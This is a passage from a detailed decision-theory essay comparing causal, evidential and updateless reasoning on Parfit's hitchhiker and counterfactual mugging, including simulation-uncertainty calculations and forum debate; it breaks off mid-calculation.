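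Another commenter replied that no general procedure can distinguish a person from a simulation of that person. One could replace someone's neurons with tiny machines one by one, move the result into software, and eventually prove theorems about the software instead of running it. The commenter argued that decision theory cannot have one set of rules for people and another for their simulations, because there is no sharp boundary between these steps. Leong compared the simulation to a forged autograph. He argued that a signature matching Michael Jackson's atom for atom is still a forgery if somebody else wrote it, and that an observer outside the universe could see who did. He accepts that some simulations might be the person in some sense, but does not accept that all of them are.

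The forgery example does not help Leong against a detailed simulation. A buyer who cannot tell a forged autograph from a genuine one should still consider how many forgeries are in circulation. An agent in front of a full box is in a similar position if the predictor's simulations have experiences like its own. If the simulations have no experiences, Neal's point about unconscious simulations applies, and CDT tells the agent to take the extra $1,000.

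## Parfit's hitchhiker: a driver who predicts without simulating

In transparent Newcomb, the simulation argument works if the predictor shows a full box to a simulated agent whose experiences are like the real agent's. Parfit's hitchhiker has almost the same payoffs, but the predictor is an ordinary driver who probably doesn't simulate anyone.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines someone whose car breaks down in a desert. The traveller promises a stranger, the only other driver nearby, a large reward for a ride home, but can pay it only on arrival. This traveller never does what they believe will be worse for them, and always gives away a lie by blushing or changing their tone of voice. Paying once home would be worse for them, so they know they would break the promise. The stranger can tell they are lying and leaves the traveller in the desert.

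Later discussions often follow the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). The hitchhiker is dying of thirst. The driver, who is as selfish as the hitchhiker, is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his life studying small involuntary facial expressions. Ekman asks whether the hitchhiker will give him $100 from an ATM when they reach town. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* raises the payment to $1,000 and suggests valuing the hitchhiker's life at $1,000,000. Ekman does not want to pursue the debt in small claims court, so he will drive only if he expects to be paid. As Arbital notes, his motives are understandable, unlike those of the mysterious beings who fill boxes in similar problems.

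### Why a causal agent never reaches town

Once in town, an agent who follows CDT reasons that it will survive whether or not it pays, since nothing it does at an ATM can put it back in the desert, and that paying costs $1,000. EDT also advises against paying, because the agent can already see that it is in town, and paying would give it no further evidence of that. The agent can foresee this reasoning while still in the desert, so it may say that it will pay, but it does not believe it. Ekman sees this and drives off. Arbital describes the agent as having "helpless knowledge" of what it will do in town, which it cannot stop its face from showing. Ekman can also ask whether it is trying to think one thing now while expecting to think another in town, and watch its face as it answers.

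A causal agent in the desert has reason to bind itself to pay if it can, because a binding pledge would alter its expression and so cause the rescue. Parfit discusses a theory on which each person should do whatever makes their own life go best. He accepts that people who always follow it may do worse than others, but denies that this refutes the theory, since on this theory they should acquire a different disposition if they can. He gives the example of a man who must open a safe or a robber will shoot his children one by one. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not, and Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". By the same reasoning, a hitchhiker does well to become someone who pays, but still acts irrationally when paying.

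Parfit's hitchhiker closely resembles transparent Newcomb. Being in town corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying the fare corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. The driver's rule is simpler, though. It can only concern what the agent would do in town, because a hitchhiker left in the desert has no choice to make, whereas the rule in transparent Newcomb could concern what the agent would do on seeing either a full or an empty box. Some people who would take both boxes still think that the hitchhiker should pay, perhaps because the driver has saved a life and the hitchhiker has made a promise. On Arbital, honesty is set aside and the question is only whether an ideally selfish agent would survive.

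If the driver never errs, a non-payer in town is a contradiction, like a two-boxer who really sees a full box. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a forum post, considers letting the driver pick up a non-payer by chance once in 10,000 times. This makes the situation possible again, but an agent might reasonably treat a perfect driver differently from one who errs even that rarely. The post instead proposes that the driver predicts how the agent would respond to the observation of being in town. An agent can have a definite response to an input that it will never truthfully receive. The driver could find out this response by running a simulation, which gives the input to somebody, but may also have ways to find it out without doing so.

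### Three drivers

Suppose first that the driver scans the hitchhiker and simulates the trip. The simulated agent remembers the desert and the ride, stands in front of an ATM, and pays or refuses. The driver gives the real hitchhiker a ride only if the simulated one pays. An agent who seems to be in town might therefore be the simulation, and the full-box calculation applies unchanged. If the driver never errs, an agent who expects to pay does $499,000 better by paying.

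A driver who reads the hitchhiker's present intention, as Ekman does, learns the same thing without creating anyone who seems to be in town. His decision depends only on the behaviour of a thirsty person who can see the desert all around. An agent standing outside a bank in town knows it is not in that position. It therefore knows that paying cannot affect the driver's decision, so it has no causal reason to pay, and under CDT it should keep the $1,000.

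A third driver might rely on statistics, keeping a record of past passengers and sorting new ones by age, profession or manner of speaking. Again, only the real passenger ever seems to be in town, as with Neal's predictor who goes by schooling or blood pressure. A hitchhiker who knows which group the driver will put them in has a further reason not to pay. The driver treats payers and non-payers within a group alike, so even a binding decision to pay, made in the desert, would not improve the chance of a ride.

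The driver's method of prediction matters a great deal for CDT with simulation uncertainty, but some rivals to CDT treat the simulating driver and Ekman alike. According to Arbital, an agent following timeless decision theory reasons that if its algorithm had produced a refusal in town, it would have died in the desert. This reasoning requires only that the prediction depends on what the algorithm produces, whether the driver learned that from a simulation or from a face.

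### The hitchhiker's own forecast

Ekman's version may still involve a simulation, run in the hitchhiker's head. Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes the person in the desert as running a model of their future decision procedure to predict what they will do in town. The entry uses this to explain functional decision theory, on which paying in town means that the earlier model also "pays". A causal theorist might borrow the idea. The model chooses first, the hitchhiker's face shows its choice, Ekman decides whether to drive, and the real agent chooses last. An agent who seems to be in town could then ask whether it is the model.

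This order of events is the right one for CDT. The assumption that the simulated agent cares about the real one is also easier to accept than usual, because the hitchhiker makes the forecast and their own life is at stake. But a forecast need not contain anyone who believes they are in town. The hitchhiker can infer in one step that they will have no reason to pay and so will not. Even someone who pictures the street and the bank in detail still knows they are in the desert. For the forecast to count as a simulation, the imagined person would have to forget the sun and the thirst and believe they had arrived. This may happen in a dream or delirium, but Ekman's method does not depend on it.

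A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether the hitchhiker's problem is really Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays someone for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not they drink it. Another reader answered that the toxin puzzle is about whether one can intend an act while also intending to change one's mind, whereas the hitchhiker's problem is about someone else's prediction. The two problems nearly coincide if the driver reads only present intentions. The ride is then the reward for intending to pay, and the hitchhiker cannot form that intention because they foresee abandoning it. Doubting in town whether they are real or simulated would help only if they could foresee that doubt, and they would have little reason for it in front of a real bank, after a ride from a man who reads faces.

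### An imperfect driver as an occasional simulator

Real drivers make mistakes, but Arbital points out that the problem still arises if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, provided that the change in the chance of survival is worth more than the fare. Cooper and colleagues show how to apply the simulation argument to such predictors. They use their earlier coin-tossing predictor to model one who is simply 75 percent accurate, filling the box with probability 0.75 for one-boxers and 0.25 for two-boxers. In that model, the agent's credence in being simulated is 1/3 by thirding and 1/4 by halfing. The coin and the simulation reproduce the predictor's record, but neither is part of the original description.

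The method also works for a driver who rescues payers with probability *a* and non-payers with a lower probability *b*. It models him as simulating the hitchhiker with probability *a* − *b*, and otherwise offering a ride with probability *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*), whether or not the hitchhiker would pay. If he rescues 90 percent of payers and 10 percent of non-payers, the model has him simulate with probability 0.8 and otherwise toss a fair coin to decide whether to offer a ride. Payers then get a ride with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and non-payers with probability 0.1.

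Take an agent who seems to be in town and expects to pay. The expected number of simulated agents in this position is 0.8, and the expected number of real ones is 0.9. Thirding gives the agent a credence of 0.8/1.7, or about 47 percent, in being the simulation. If it is the simulation, paying gets the real hitchhiker rescued, who then lives and pays the fare, a gain of $999,000. If it is real, paying costs $1,000. Paying is therefore better by

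0.8/1.7 × $999,000 − 0.9/1.7 × $1,000 ≈ $469,600.

Halfing makes little difference, giving a credence of 4/9 in being the simulation and a gain from paying of about $443,400. An agent who expects to refuse has even more reason to pay, because only one real non-payer in ten gets to town. Its credence in being the simulation is 8/9, and it gains about $888,800 by paying. For an agent who expects to pay with probability *p*, the gain under thirding is (799,900 − 1,600*p*)/(0.9 + 0.8*p*) dollars. This is always positive, so certain payment is the only ratifiable policy. Updateless reasoning also favors paying, since if death in the desert counts as zero, a policy of paying is worth $899,100 in advance and a policy of refusing is worth $100,000.

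The model also supports Arbital's remark about drivers who are only fairly good. Suppose a driver rescues 51 percent of payers and 50 percent of non-payers. In the model, he simulates one hitchhiker in a hundred, and an agent who expects to pay has about 2 percent credence that she is the simulation. Paying is still better by about $18,200.

### How much doubt the argument can absorb

An agent who expects to pay, and has credence *c* in being the simulation, does better by paying whenever *c* × $999,000 exceeds (1 − *c*) × $1,000, which holds for any credence above 0.1 percent. The driver's method may matter despite this low threshold, because several doubts about being the simulation may apply at once. Since these doubts multiply, they could leave the agent more than 99.9 percent sure of being real.

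For the driver who is right nine times in ten, the possible benefit of paying has an expected value of 0.8 × $999,000 = $799,200, which is 888 times the expected cost of 0.9 × $1,000 = $900. The benefit falls to a tenth if the agent thinks there is only one chance in ten that the driver simulates anyone, and otherwise expects a face-reader with the same record. It falls by another factor of ten if what the agent sees in town is ten times as likely in reality as in a simulation, and by another if the simulated agent values the real one's survival a tenth as much as the real agent does. Paying still comes out ahead under any two of these conditions, but all three together reduce the benefit to about $799, which is less than the cost, so CDT recommends refusal.

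How much evidence a long and detailed stay in town provides depends on what the driver would simulate. Suppose the agent has spent an hour there, read a newspaper and recognised a song in a café. These details are evidence of being real only to the extent that a simulation would be less likely to contain them. A driver who wants to know what the agent does after an hour in town has to simulate the hour or give the simulated agent memories of one. The agent also does not know beforehand what the newspaper should contain, so it has little to check the details against. If these details are ten times as likely in reality as in a simulation, a payer's credence in being the simulation falls from 47 percent to about 8 percent. They would have to be 888 times as likely for that credence to fall low enough.

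The driver needs to run the simulation only until the agent pays or clearly fails to. If he treats a day's delay as a refusal and stops the simulation there, an agent who wakes up in town on the second morning is real and gains nothing by paying. But if an agent plans to wait until then, its simulation will show it refusing, so the driver will usually leave it in the desert. On the first day, the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation, so a CDT agent pays before the deadline.

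Doubt about the driver's method is harder to set aside, because a man in a car with no equipment is unlikely to be simulating anyone's mind. For CDT to recommend paying, an agent who expects to pay must think there is more than one chance in 888 that the driver is running a simulation. An agent who expects to refuse needs only more than one chance in 8,000, because a driver who only reads faces would be less likely to have brought it to town. Between these figures, CDT does not settle on either act. At one chance in 2,000, for example, the only ratifiable policy is to pay with probability of about 0.37. The driver then rescues the agent about 40 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if the agent were certain to pay. A small chance of being simulated may therefore give a non-payer a reason to pay without reproducing the updateless verdict.

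### Whether the driver's record justifies the credence

The 47 percent came from one model, and other models fit the same record. Cooper and colleagues note that if some number of simulations reproduces a predictor's behaviour, so does a larger number, because the predictor can ignore the extra ones. The following drivers all rescue 90 percent of payers and 10 percent of non-payers. The credences are for an agent who seems to be in town, expects to pay and knows the driver's method.

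| What the driver does | Credence in being a simulation | Gain from paying in town |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates with probability 0.8, otherwise tosses a coin | 47% | $469,600 |
| Always simulates, but does the opposite one time in ten | 53% | $420,200 |
| As in the first row, but runs two simulations and ignores one | 64% | $319,300 |
| Reads faces and simulates nobody | 0% | −$1,000 |

In the first three rows, the gain multiplied by the expected number of agents who seem to be in town is always $798,300, so the recommendation does not change with the model. Cooper and colleagues prove that the same holds generally for models of this kind. Someone who only wants CDT to arrive at the best policy can therefore choose whichever model is most convenient.

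The fourth row is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what to believe. Cooper and colleagues write that they are looking for beliefs that *justify* good policies, not just for the policies. The driver's record establishes how often he is right, which is the same for all four drivers, so it cannot show that he simulates anyone. An agent who knows that the driver only reads faces knows that the first three descriptions are false, and it cannot adopt a credence of 47 percent just because that credence would lead it to pay. In CDT, the agent starts with its beliefs and uses them to evaluate acts.

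One reply, mentioned earlier, is that an agent should identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, including a bare prediction. Cooper and colleagues also allow an agent to think it might be something whose observations differ in part from its own. Their example is twins in a prisoner's dilemma who reason alike but wear differently coloured shoes. If each twin could be sure from the shoes which one she was, CDT would no longer match the best policy. That is true, but it is again a reason to adopt a belief for the sake of the policy it supports. The hitchhiker would have to accept that, despite the street and the bank, it may be a forecast made in a desert, which is stranger than a mistake about shoes. Cooper and colleagues' generalisation of thirding, which does not use explicit simulations, raises the same question about what its credences mean.

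Another reply is that human prediction may involve more simulation than it seems to. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that people understand one another by simulating the other person's situation in their own minds. Cooper and colleagues mention this literature but find it unclear how it bears on an agent's doubt about who it is. A driver who imagines himself in the hitchhiker's place does imagine being in town with the fare in hand, but the person he imagines has the driver's mind and probably very few experiences, so a hitchhiker has little reason to think they might be that person.

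The model therefore justifies the credence when the driver simulates the agent, and a lower credence when the agent does not know how the driver predicts. If the driver is known to predict by reading faces, the model is circular.

### Minds that nobody runs

A more radical proposal does not require the driver to simulate anyone. *SUDT*, a forum post that sets out a simplified updateless theory, defends updateless verdicts using "l-zombies", or logical zombies. An l-zombie is a person who could have existed but doesn't. There is a computation that would reproduce this person's thoughts, but nobody ever runs it. The post's main example involves a coin, but the argument applies equally well to the hitchhiker. When Ekman leaves a non-payer in the desert, nobody ever stands in town and refuses to pay, but Ekman leaves them because they would have refused there. An agent who seems to be in town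 should then consider that it may be an l-zombie, and pay so that the real hitchhiker lives.

One objection is that anyone who wonders whether they are an l-zombie is thinking, so something must be running them. A defender can answer that the l-zombie's computation includes the same objection, word for word. Everyone who actually thinks "I exist" is right, and it usually does no harm that a mind nobody runs would falsely conclude the same. The hitchhiker's case is an exception because a real person lives or dies according to what the mind in town would do. On this defence, an agent may believe that it exists but should not rely on that belief when it chooses. That is a reason to act as an updateless agent would, but it does not supply the credence above 0.1 percent that CDT requires, because there is no expected number of unrun minds to weigh against the 0.9 real ones.

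A commenter on *SUDT* objected that a selfish agent need not care what happens in worlds it doesn't inhabit. The author agreed that such an agent should choose differently, because a decision theory takes an agent's values as given. But when the author tried to imagine being an l-zombie who could influence the real world, they did not expect to stop caring about it. The author added that indifference to other worlds gives no clear guidance when a choice determines whether the agent exists as a conscious observer, since the answer then depends on how the agent values outcomes in which it does not exist. The hitchhiker faces such a choice, because someone who would refuse to pay in town usually never gets there.

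According to the post, its argument is even stronger if every possible experience occurs somewhere, as it might in an infinite universe. Then someone really does have the experience of standing in town and wondering whether to pay, even if Ekman drove off. But a CDT agent would pay only if that person's choice caused the prediction. Ekman acts on the hitchhiker's expression, which comes from an expectation the hitchhiker formed by reasoning in the desert. No choice in town is part of this sequence, whether the person choosing is far away or is a mind that nobody runs. A causal agent could therefore grant everything the post claims about l-zombies and still keep the $1,000.

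## Counterfactual mugging: paying after the coin has fallen

In counterfactual mugging, a real agent who pays gets nothing in return, whereas an agent who leaves the $1,000 in front of a full box still gets $1,000,000, and a hitchhiker who pays the driver is still alive. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a visit from Omega, a predictor whom the agent knows to be completely honest. Omega says that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. Tails is thus the asking branch, and heads is the paying branch. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the toss, and its choice affects only whether it keeps its $100.

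Nesov rules out some easy reasons for paying. The offer is unique and the agent will never see Omega again, so a reputation for paying wouldn't help it. He also supposes that the coin comes up tails in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some world. Hardly any versions of the agent saw heads, so it can't be paying for their benefit.

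Similar cases predate counterfactual mugging. In *Good and Real*, Gary Drescher discusses a form of Newcomb's problem with two simulations, and argues that the agent should leave the $1,000 behind even when the large box is empty. He later wrote that Nesov's version makes the point more clearly, because it uses one simulation and the agent is told how the coin fell, rather than having to deduce it as in the book. A reader of Nesov's post found another precursor in the work of someone named Korff, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described in 2007.

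### What paying is worth before the toss

Before the toss, the two branches are equally probable. A policy of paying is therefore worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying with probability *q* is worth *q* × $4,950, so the updateless verdict is to pay for certain. After the toss, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, according to the entry on the problem at LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place. Paying cannot change how the coin fell, and an agent who already knows that it came up tails gets no evidence of a reward by deciding to pay.

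Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, models the problem as a short computer program. The post introduced what later became known as updateless decision theory. Dai treats the agent as a procedure, S, which receives everything the agent remembers and perceives as its input and returns an act. The world is a program that calls S. Dai swaps the two sides of the coin, but with Nesov's labels the program works as follows:

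- The agent's balance starts at $100.
- On tails, the program runs S with the input "tails". If S returns "give $100", the balance falls by $100.
- On heads, the program runs Omega's prediction procedure to find out what S would return for the input "tails". If the answer is "give $100", the balance rises by $10,000.

If the prediction is always right, an agent that pays ends with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 either way, which is again $4,950 less on average.

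When S receives the input "tails", it works out which parts of the world program depend on what it returns for that input, and chooses the output with the best average result, without setting the probability of heads to zero. It can ignore the other parts, because they contribute the same amount whatever S returns. In many ordinary problems, this lets S ignore everything that its evidence contradicts, so it acts as though it had updated. Dai gives the example of predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn, where the best procedure makes the same predictions as ordinary Bayesian reasoning. In counterfactual mugging, S cannot ignore the heads branch, because Omega's prediction there depends on what S does on tails.

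The prediction does not have to be very accurate. Suppose Omega rewards payers with probability *a* and refusers with probability *b*. Paying is the better policy if 0.5 × (*a* − *b*) × $10,000 is more than 0.5 × $100, which is true whenever *a* exceeds *b* by more than one percentage point.

Gary Drescher suspected that such models might presuppose the answer they are meant to give. Whoever writes the program decides that Omega examines the same S whose output the agent is choosing. They could instead give Omega a separate procedure that in fact returns the same answers as S, but would still return them if S returned something else. Drescher showed that a change like this makes two-boxing the better choice in the model of transparent Newcomb, and here it would make refusing the better choice. He agreed with Dai's way of writing the program but thought it still needed justification.

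### One simulation in the paying branch

The simulation argument does not need to treat the two procedures as one. Suppose that Omega predicts by running a simulation of the agent, and does so only when it needs a prediction:

1. Omega tosses the coin.
2. On tails, Omega tells the real agent that the coin came up tails and asks for $100.
3. On heads, Omega starts a simulation of the agent, tells the simulated agent that the coin came up *tails*, and asks for $100.
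4. If the simulated agent pays, Omega gives the real agent $10,000.

The falsehood in the third step is necessary because Omega wants to know what the agent does when told it has lost. Someone therefore hears "tails" whichever way the coin falls, so hearing it doesn't reveal which branch they are in. In Dai's program, both branches now call S with the same input, "tails".

Thirding gives an agent who hears the request a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation, because the expected numbers of simulated and real agents who hear it are both 1/2. Halfing gives the same credence, because each outcome has a prior probability of 1/2 and exactly one agent who hears the request. Some halfers would also count the real agent waiting in the paying branch, and then update on having heard the request. Their credence in being the simulation is 1/3, and they still gain about $3,267 in expectation by paying.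 The table gives the money that the real agent gains or loses.

| | You are simulated, and the coin came up heads | You are real, and the coin came up tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10,000 | −100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from paying | +10,000 | −100 |

At even credence, CDT values paying at

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

more than refusing. This is the updateless calculation with the same numbers in the same places. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the causal gain does not have to be doubled to equal the difference between the policies, because the expected number of agents who hear the request is exactly one. Neither the credence nor the gain depends on what the agent expects to do, so paying for certain is the only ratifiable policy. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, the forum post that also applied the argument to Newcomb's problem, reaches the same recommendation for a reward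 of $1,000,000, and its author likewise assumes that Omega makes a prediction only on heads. The agreement is an instance of a more general theorem in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, where SIA is another name for thirding.

Some readers of Nesov's post also proposed the argument. One described paying as a chance to move $100 out of a simulation that is about to end and multiply it many times over. Another supposed that Omega runs the simulation before it tosses the coin, so a simulated agent hears the request whichever way the coin lands. Thirding then gives a credence of 2/3 in being that agent. The simulated agent's payment brings in $10,000 only if the coin comes up heads, so the expected gain from paying is 2/3 × $5,000 − 1/3 × $100 = $3,300. An expected 1.5 agents hear the request, so the policy is worth 1.5 × $3,300 = $4,950, as before.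 If Omega ran several simulations on heads, the choice between thirding and halfing would matter more.

For the argument to work, the agent needs a credence of more than 1 in 101 that it is the simulation, compared with 1 in 1,001 in Newcomb's problem, because the reward is only a hundred times the payment. If the agent is unsure how Omega predicts, it must think there is more than a 1 in 100 chance that Omega simulates it. If it would care only about itself when simulated, it loses an expected $50 by paying.

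### Whether this is still Nesov's problem

An updateless agent knows that the coin came up tails, but pays because it still gives weight to the heads branch, which it knows is unreal. A causal agent would ignore that branch if it knew the branch was unreal. On the simulation argument, it pays because it might be the simulation, in which case the coin came up heads and the real agent will receive $10,000 if the simulation pays. This is much like buying a lottery ticket after the draw but before hearing the result, which makes sense if the price is right.

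Nesov wanted to know whether giving up $100 for "only counterfactual benefit" can count as winning. The causal agent pays because it thinks it has an even chance of an actual benefit, so its reason for paying does not answer his question. He also stipulated that Omega is trustworthy, without "word-twisting", and that the facts are as Omega says. An agent who knows this and hears Omega say "tails" knows that the coin came up tails, so its credence in being the simulation is zero and CDT recommends keeping the $100. For the simulated agent, Omega's statements that the coin came up tails and that nothing else depends on the choice are both false.

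A defender of the simulation argument might ask how the agent knows that Omega is honest. One reader suggested imagining a world in which Omega has long kept such promises. That record would cover what Omega says to real people, but a simulated agent would remember it too, so an agent could trust the record completely and still wonder whether Omega was now speaking to a real person. The doubt is therefore reasonable for most agents who could actually face this situation. But a thought experiment can stipulate knowledge that would be hard to acquire, and if Omega would not lie even to a simulation, the agent has to reason differently.

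The prediction may not involve a simulation. One reply under Nesov's post suggests that Omega could work out the decision without creating a morally significant being, perhaps by checking whether the agent follows a certain decision theory. This method is plausible here, since few people would hand over the money unless an argument like Nesov's had persuaded them. Nobody would then hear the request in the branch where Omega pays out. An updateless agent still pays, but a causal agent who knows the method refuses, like the hitchhiker who knows that the driver only reads faces.

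An agent who thinks Omega may simulate people and mislead its simulations has a causal reason to pay, so the argument does solve that version of the problem. But that version is easier than Nesov's, in which the agent has no such doubt left when it chooses. There, CDT still recommends refusing, while updateless reasoning recommends paying.

### The case for refusing

Someone who refuses to pay can accept the figure of $4,950. They can also accept that it would have been good, before the toss, to be someone who pays, and that their refusal would have cost them $10,000 if the coin had come up heads. But it came up tails, so they can now only keep $100 or lose it. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* argued that the information one has when choosing is the natural information to use, and that refusing also wins, "at least in this world".

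This answer is stronger than the two-boxer's. A one-boxer can point out that two-boxers end up poorer, but of two people who have both just heard "tails", the one who pays is poorer. Payers do better on average over both outcomes of the coin, but no real person who hands over the money gains by it, and those who receive $10,000 never hand over anything. In what a LessWrong discussion calls "all-upside" cases, such as Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, an updateless theory gives the agent a better result in its current situation. Counterfactual mugging is a "mixed-upside" case, in which the benefit goes to other possible selves. One can therefore consistently take one box and pay the driver, but refuse Omega.

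Critics who reject updateless reasoning even in cases where the agent who follows it benefits are unlikely to accept it in counterfactual mugging. *On Functional Decision Theory* calls functional decision theory's recommendations "insane" in several cases, including transparent Newcomb, where the agent who follows them at least leaves with a million dollars.

Another commenter on Nesov's post thought Omega's request was unreasonable because it confuses two kinds of commitment. Omega rewards people for a commitment that would have made sense before the toss, but asks for the money afterwards. By then the agent has learned something relevant, and rational people are supposed to act on what they learn. On this view, an agent who still acts as it would have before the toss is ignoring evidence.

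The small sum may also make paying look more attractive than it is. One reader changed the offer so that, on heads, Omega would have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence, but on tails it asks the agent to murder 15 people. Some commenters said they would do it. Another objected that anyone who seems to receive such a request has more likely gone insane, but someone replied that this was a dodge and asked what the agent should do if sane. If the benefit on heads is great enough, comparing policies by their expected consequences favours murder, and so does the simulation argument, because it uses the same calculation. A causal agent who is sure of being real can decline simply because the deaths would achieve nothing.

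### Commitments that nobody made

According to LessWrong, people who hold different decision theories generally agree that an agent who can commit itself in advance should do so. Nesov describes a contract under which the agent loses $1,000 to a third party if it refuses Omega. CDT then recommends paying, since refusing costs ten times as much as paying. But the agent in Nesov's problem had no chance to sign a contract, so anyone who argues from commitment has to explain why the agent should act on a commitment it never made.

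Several commenters thought that a rational agent would not need the contract if it always acted as it would have committed itself to act. According to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, removing the need for such commitments is one of the main attractions of theories in this family. One commenter's rule was to take any action that one's past self would have committed to, given perfect knowledge and one's current preferences. The same commenter soon noticed that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known the coin would come up tails, and so would not have committed to paying. But if the past self had only the knowledge it really had, it would not have known about the offer. The rule therefore supports paying only if the past self is assumed to know about the offer but not how the coin lands, and that assumption needs a justification.

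*Embedded Agency* (2019) points to a related limitation: deferring to an earlier self makes sense only if that self can foresee all possible situations, which real agents cannot do. Someone who has never thought about predictors has no earlier judgement about Omega to defer to, and has to form one after hearing about the coin.

A different argument, from a commenter who works on AI decision systems, is that an agent that refuses in situations like this will modify itself to pay in them. An agent using a theory that recommends refusal would therefore not choose to keep using it. This is a good reason for a designer to build an agent that pays, and for an agent that expects such offers to make itself pay. The argument is weaker for an agent that has already heard "tails". If it follows CDT and is sure that it is real, changing itself now would lose it $100 and gain it nothing. It could consistently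 agree to pay on all future tosses and refuse on this one.

Even with an advance commitment, whether paying is the better policy depends on whom the agent expects to meet. Another reader invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33 percent. An updateless agent has to judge how likely each was before it met either. It therefore cannot accept some commenters' reply that No-mega is no longer a serious possibility once Omega has appeared, because that would mean updating on what it has seen. If it considered No-mega far less likely than Omega, it still pays, but its reason depends on that earlier judgement as well as on the coin.

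### Concern for counterfactual selves

An agent might also pay because it cares about what would have happened on heads. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes updateless agents as continuing to care about possible worlds in proportion to their prior probabilities, whichever world they end up in. Such an agent would pay $100 in this world for $10,000 in a world with equal prior probability.

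Gary Drescher argues for using the coin's original odds even in everyday decisions, but finds the payment easier to justify if the coin was quantum and the many-worlds interpretation is true. The original odds then correspond to something physical, and a version of the agent really does receive the $10,000. Nesov's stipulation about the coin removes this justification. The only remaining one is concern for someone who does not exist, and an agent who wants only actual money has no evident reason to feel that concern.

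This kind of concern seems less strange in a card game that *Embedded Agency* treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it. Another player, who can predict her strategy almost perfectly but does not see her after the deal, then states the probability that the card is high. Alice loses nothing if that probability is zero, 25 cents if it is one half, and a dollar if it is one. Showing a low card saves her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, so she loses a dollar whenever her card is high. That strategy therefore costs her 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card.

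When Alice hides a low card, she gives up 25 cents to benefit the Alice who would have held a high one. According to LessWrong, Scott Garrabrant, who devised the game, prefers it because counterfactual mugging feels like a trick, whereas Alice creates the situation herself to keep a secret. People with secrets often do something similar when they refuse to answer harmless questions so that their silence about other questions reveals nothing. But they usually expect more questions, which gives them a causal reason to stay silent. If Alice will play only once, someone who refuses to pay Omega will also tell her to show the low card.

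Chris Leong and a forum user called Cousin_it independently proposed another variant, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which the agent itself benefits whichever way the coin falls. Omega asks for $100 on either outcome, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who pays in both cases always gains $9,900, while one who refuses in both gets nothing. LessWrong reports the claim that this shows an agent needs to consider more than its own branch. It does show that ignoring the other branch can lose the agent money however the coin falls. But here the agent who pays also receives the benefit, as in Newcomb's problem, so one can accept this lesson and still refuse to pay in Nesov's case.

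CDT on its own recommends refusing in this variant as well, since paying after the toss cannot cause the reward. With simulation uncertainty, it recommends paying if Omega simulates the agent hearing the opposite outcome. An agent who hears "tails" is then equally likely to be real in the tails branch or simulated in the heads branch, so paying has an expected gain of $4,950. The expected gain is the same for an agent who hears "heads", and the two add up to the $9,900.

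## Counterfactual mugging with more than one simulation

If Omega runs one simulation in the branch where it pays, exactly one agent hears the request whichever way the coin lands. But Omega may have reason to run more. A commenter on *Omega lies*, a forum post about Newcomb's problem, points out that an agent might choose at random, say by one-boxing 70 percent of the time. The commenter thinks Omega would then have to simulate the agent several times, which would make the agent much more likely to be a simulation. If so, Omega could perhaps get a causal agent to accept any bad deal by running enough simulations.

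### The $101 objection

A reader raised this problem in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, in reply to someone who had proposed the simulation argument there. Suppose Omega asks for $101 in the asking branch, and in the paying branch gives only $100 to an agent it predicts would have paid. Suppose also that, "for whatever reason", it runs two simulations in the paying branch. The expected number of simulated agents who hear the request is then 1, and the expected number of real ones is 1/2, so thirding gives an agent who hears it a credence of 2/3 in being a simulation. Paying seems to be better by

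2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33.

But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50. The reader pointed out that someone who plays often will keep losing money to Omega. After a thousand games they would be about $500 poorer. More simulations would increase the losses. With a hundred, the same reasoning would favour paying $9,000 for an even chance of having qualified for $100.

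The person who proposed the argument answered that the two simulated agents cannot each have the power to make Omega pay, so it takes two simulated payments to earn one reward. This answer identifies the mistake but is too general. The $33 figure comes from crediting each simulated agent with the full $100, although Omega never pays more than $100 in total. How much credit each agent should get depends on how Omega derives a single prediction from two choices, which the objection leaves open.

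### Three ways to use two simulations

Let *q* be the probability that the agent pays on hearing the request, and suppose that the real agent and both simulated ones randomise independently. CDT holds the other agents' policy fixed and asks how much one simulated payment raises the chance of the reward. If it raises it by *d*, paying is better by

2/3 × *d* × $100 − 1/3 × $101.

Suppose first that Omega picks one of the two simulations at random and acts on its choice. A simulated agent has an even chance of being picked, so *d* is 1/2 whatever the other one does. The gain is

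2/3 × 1/2 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 ≈ −$0.33,

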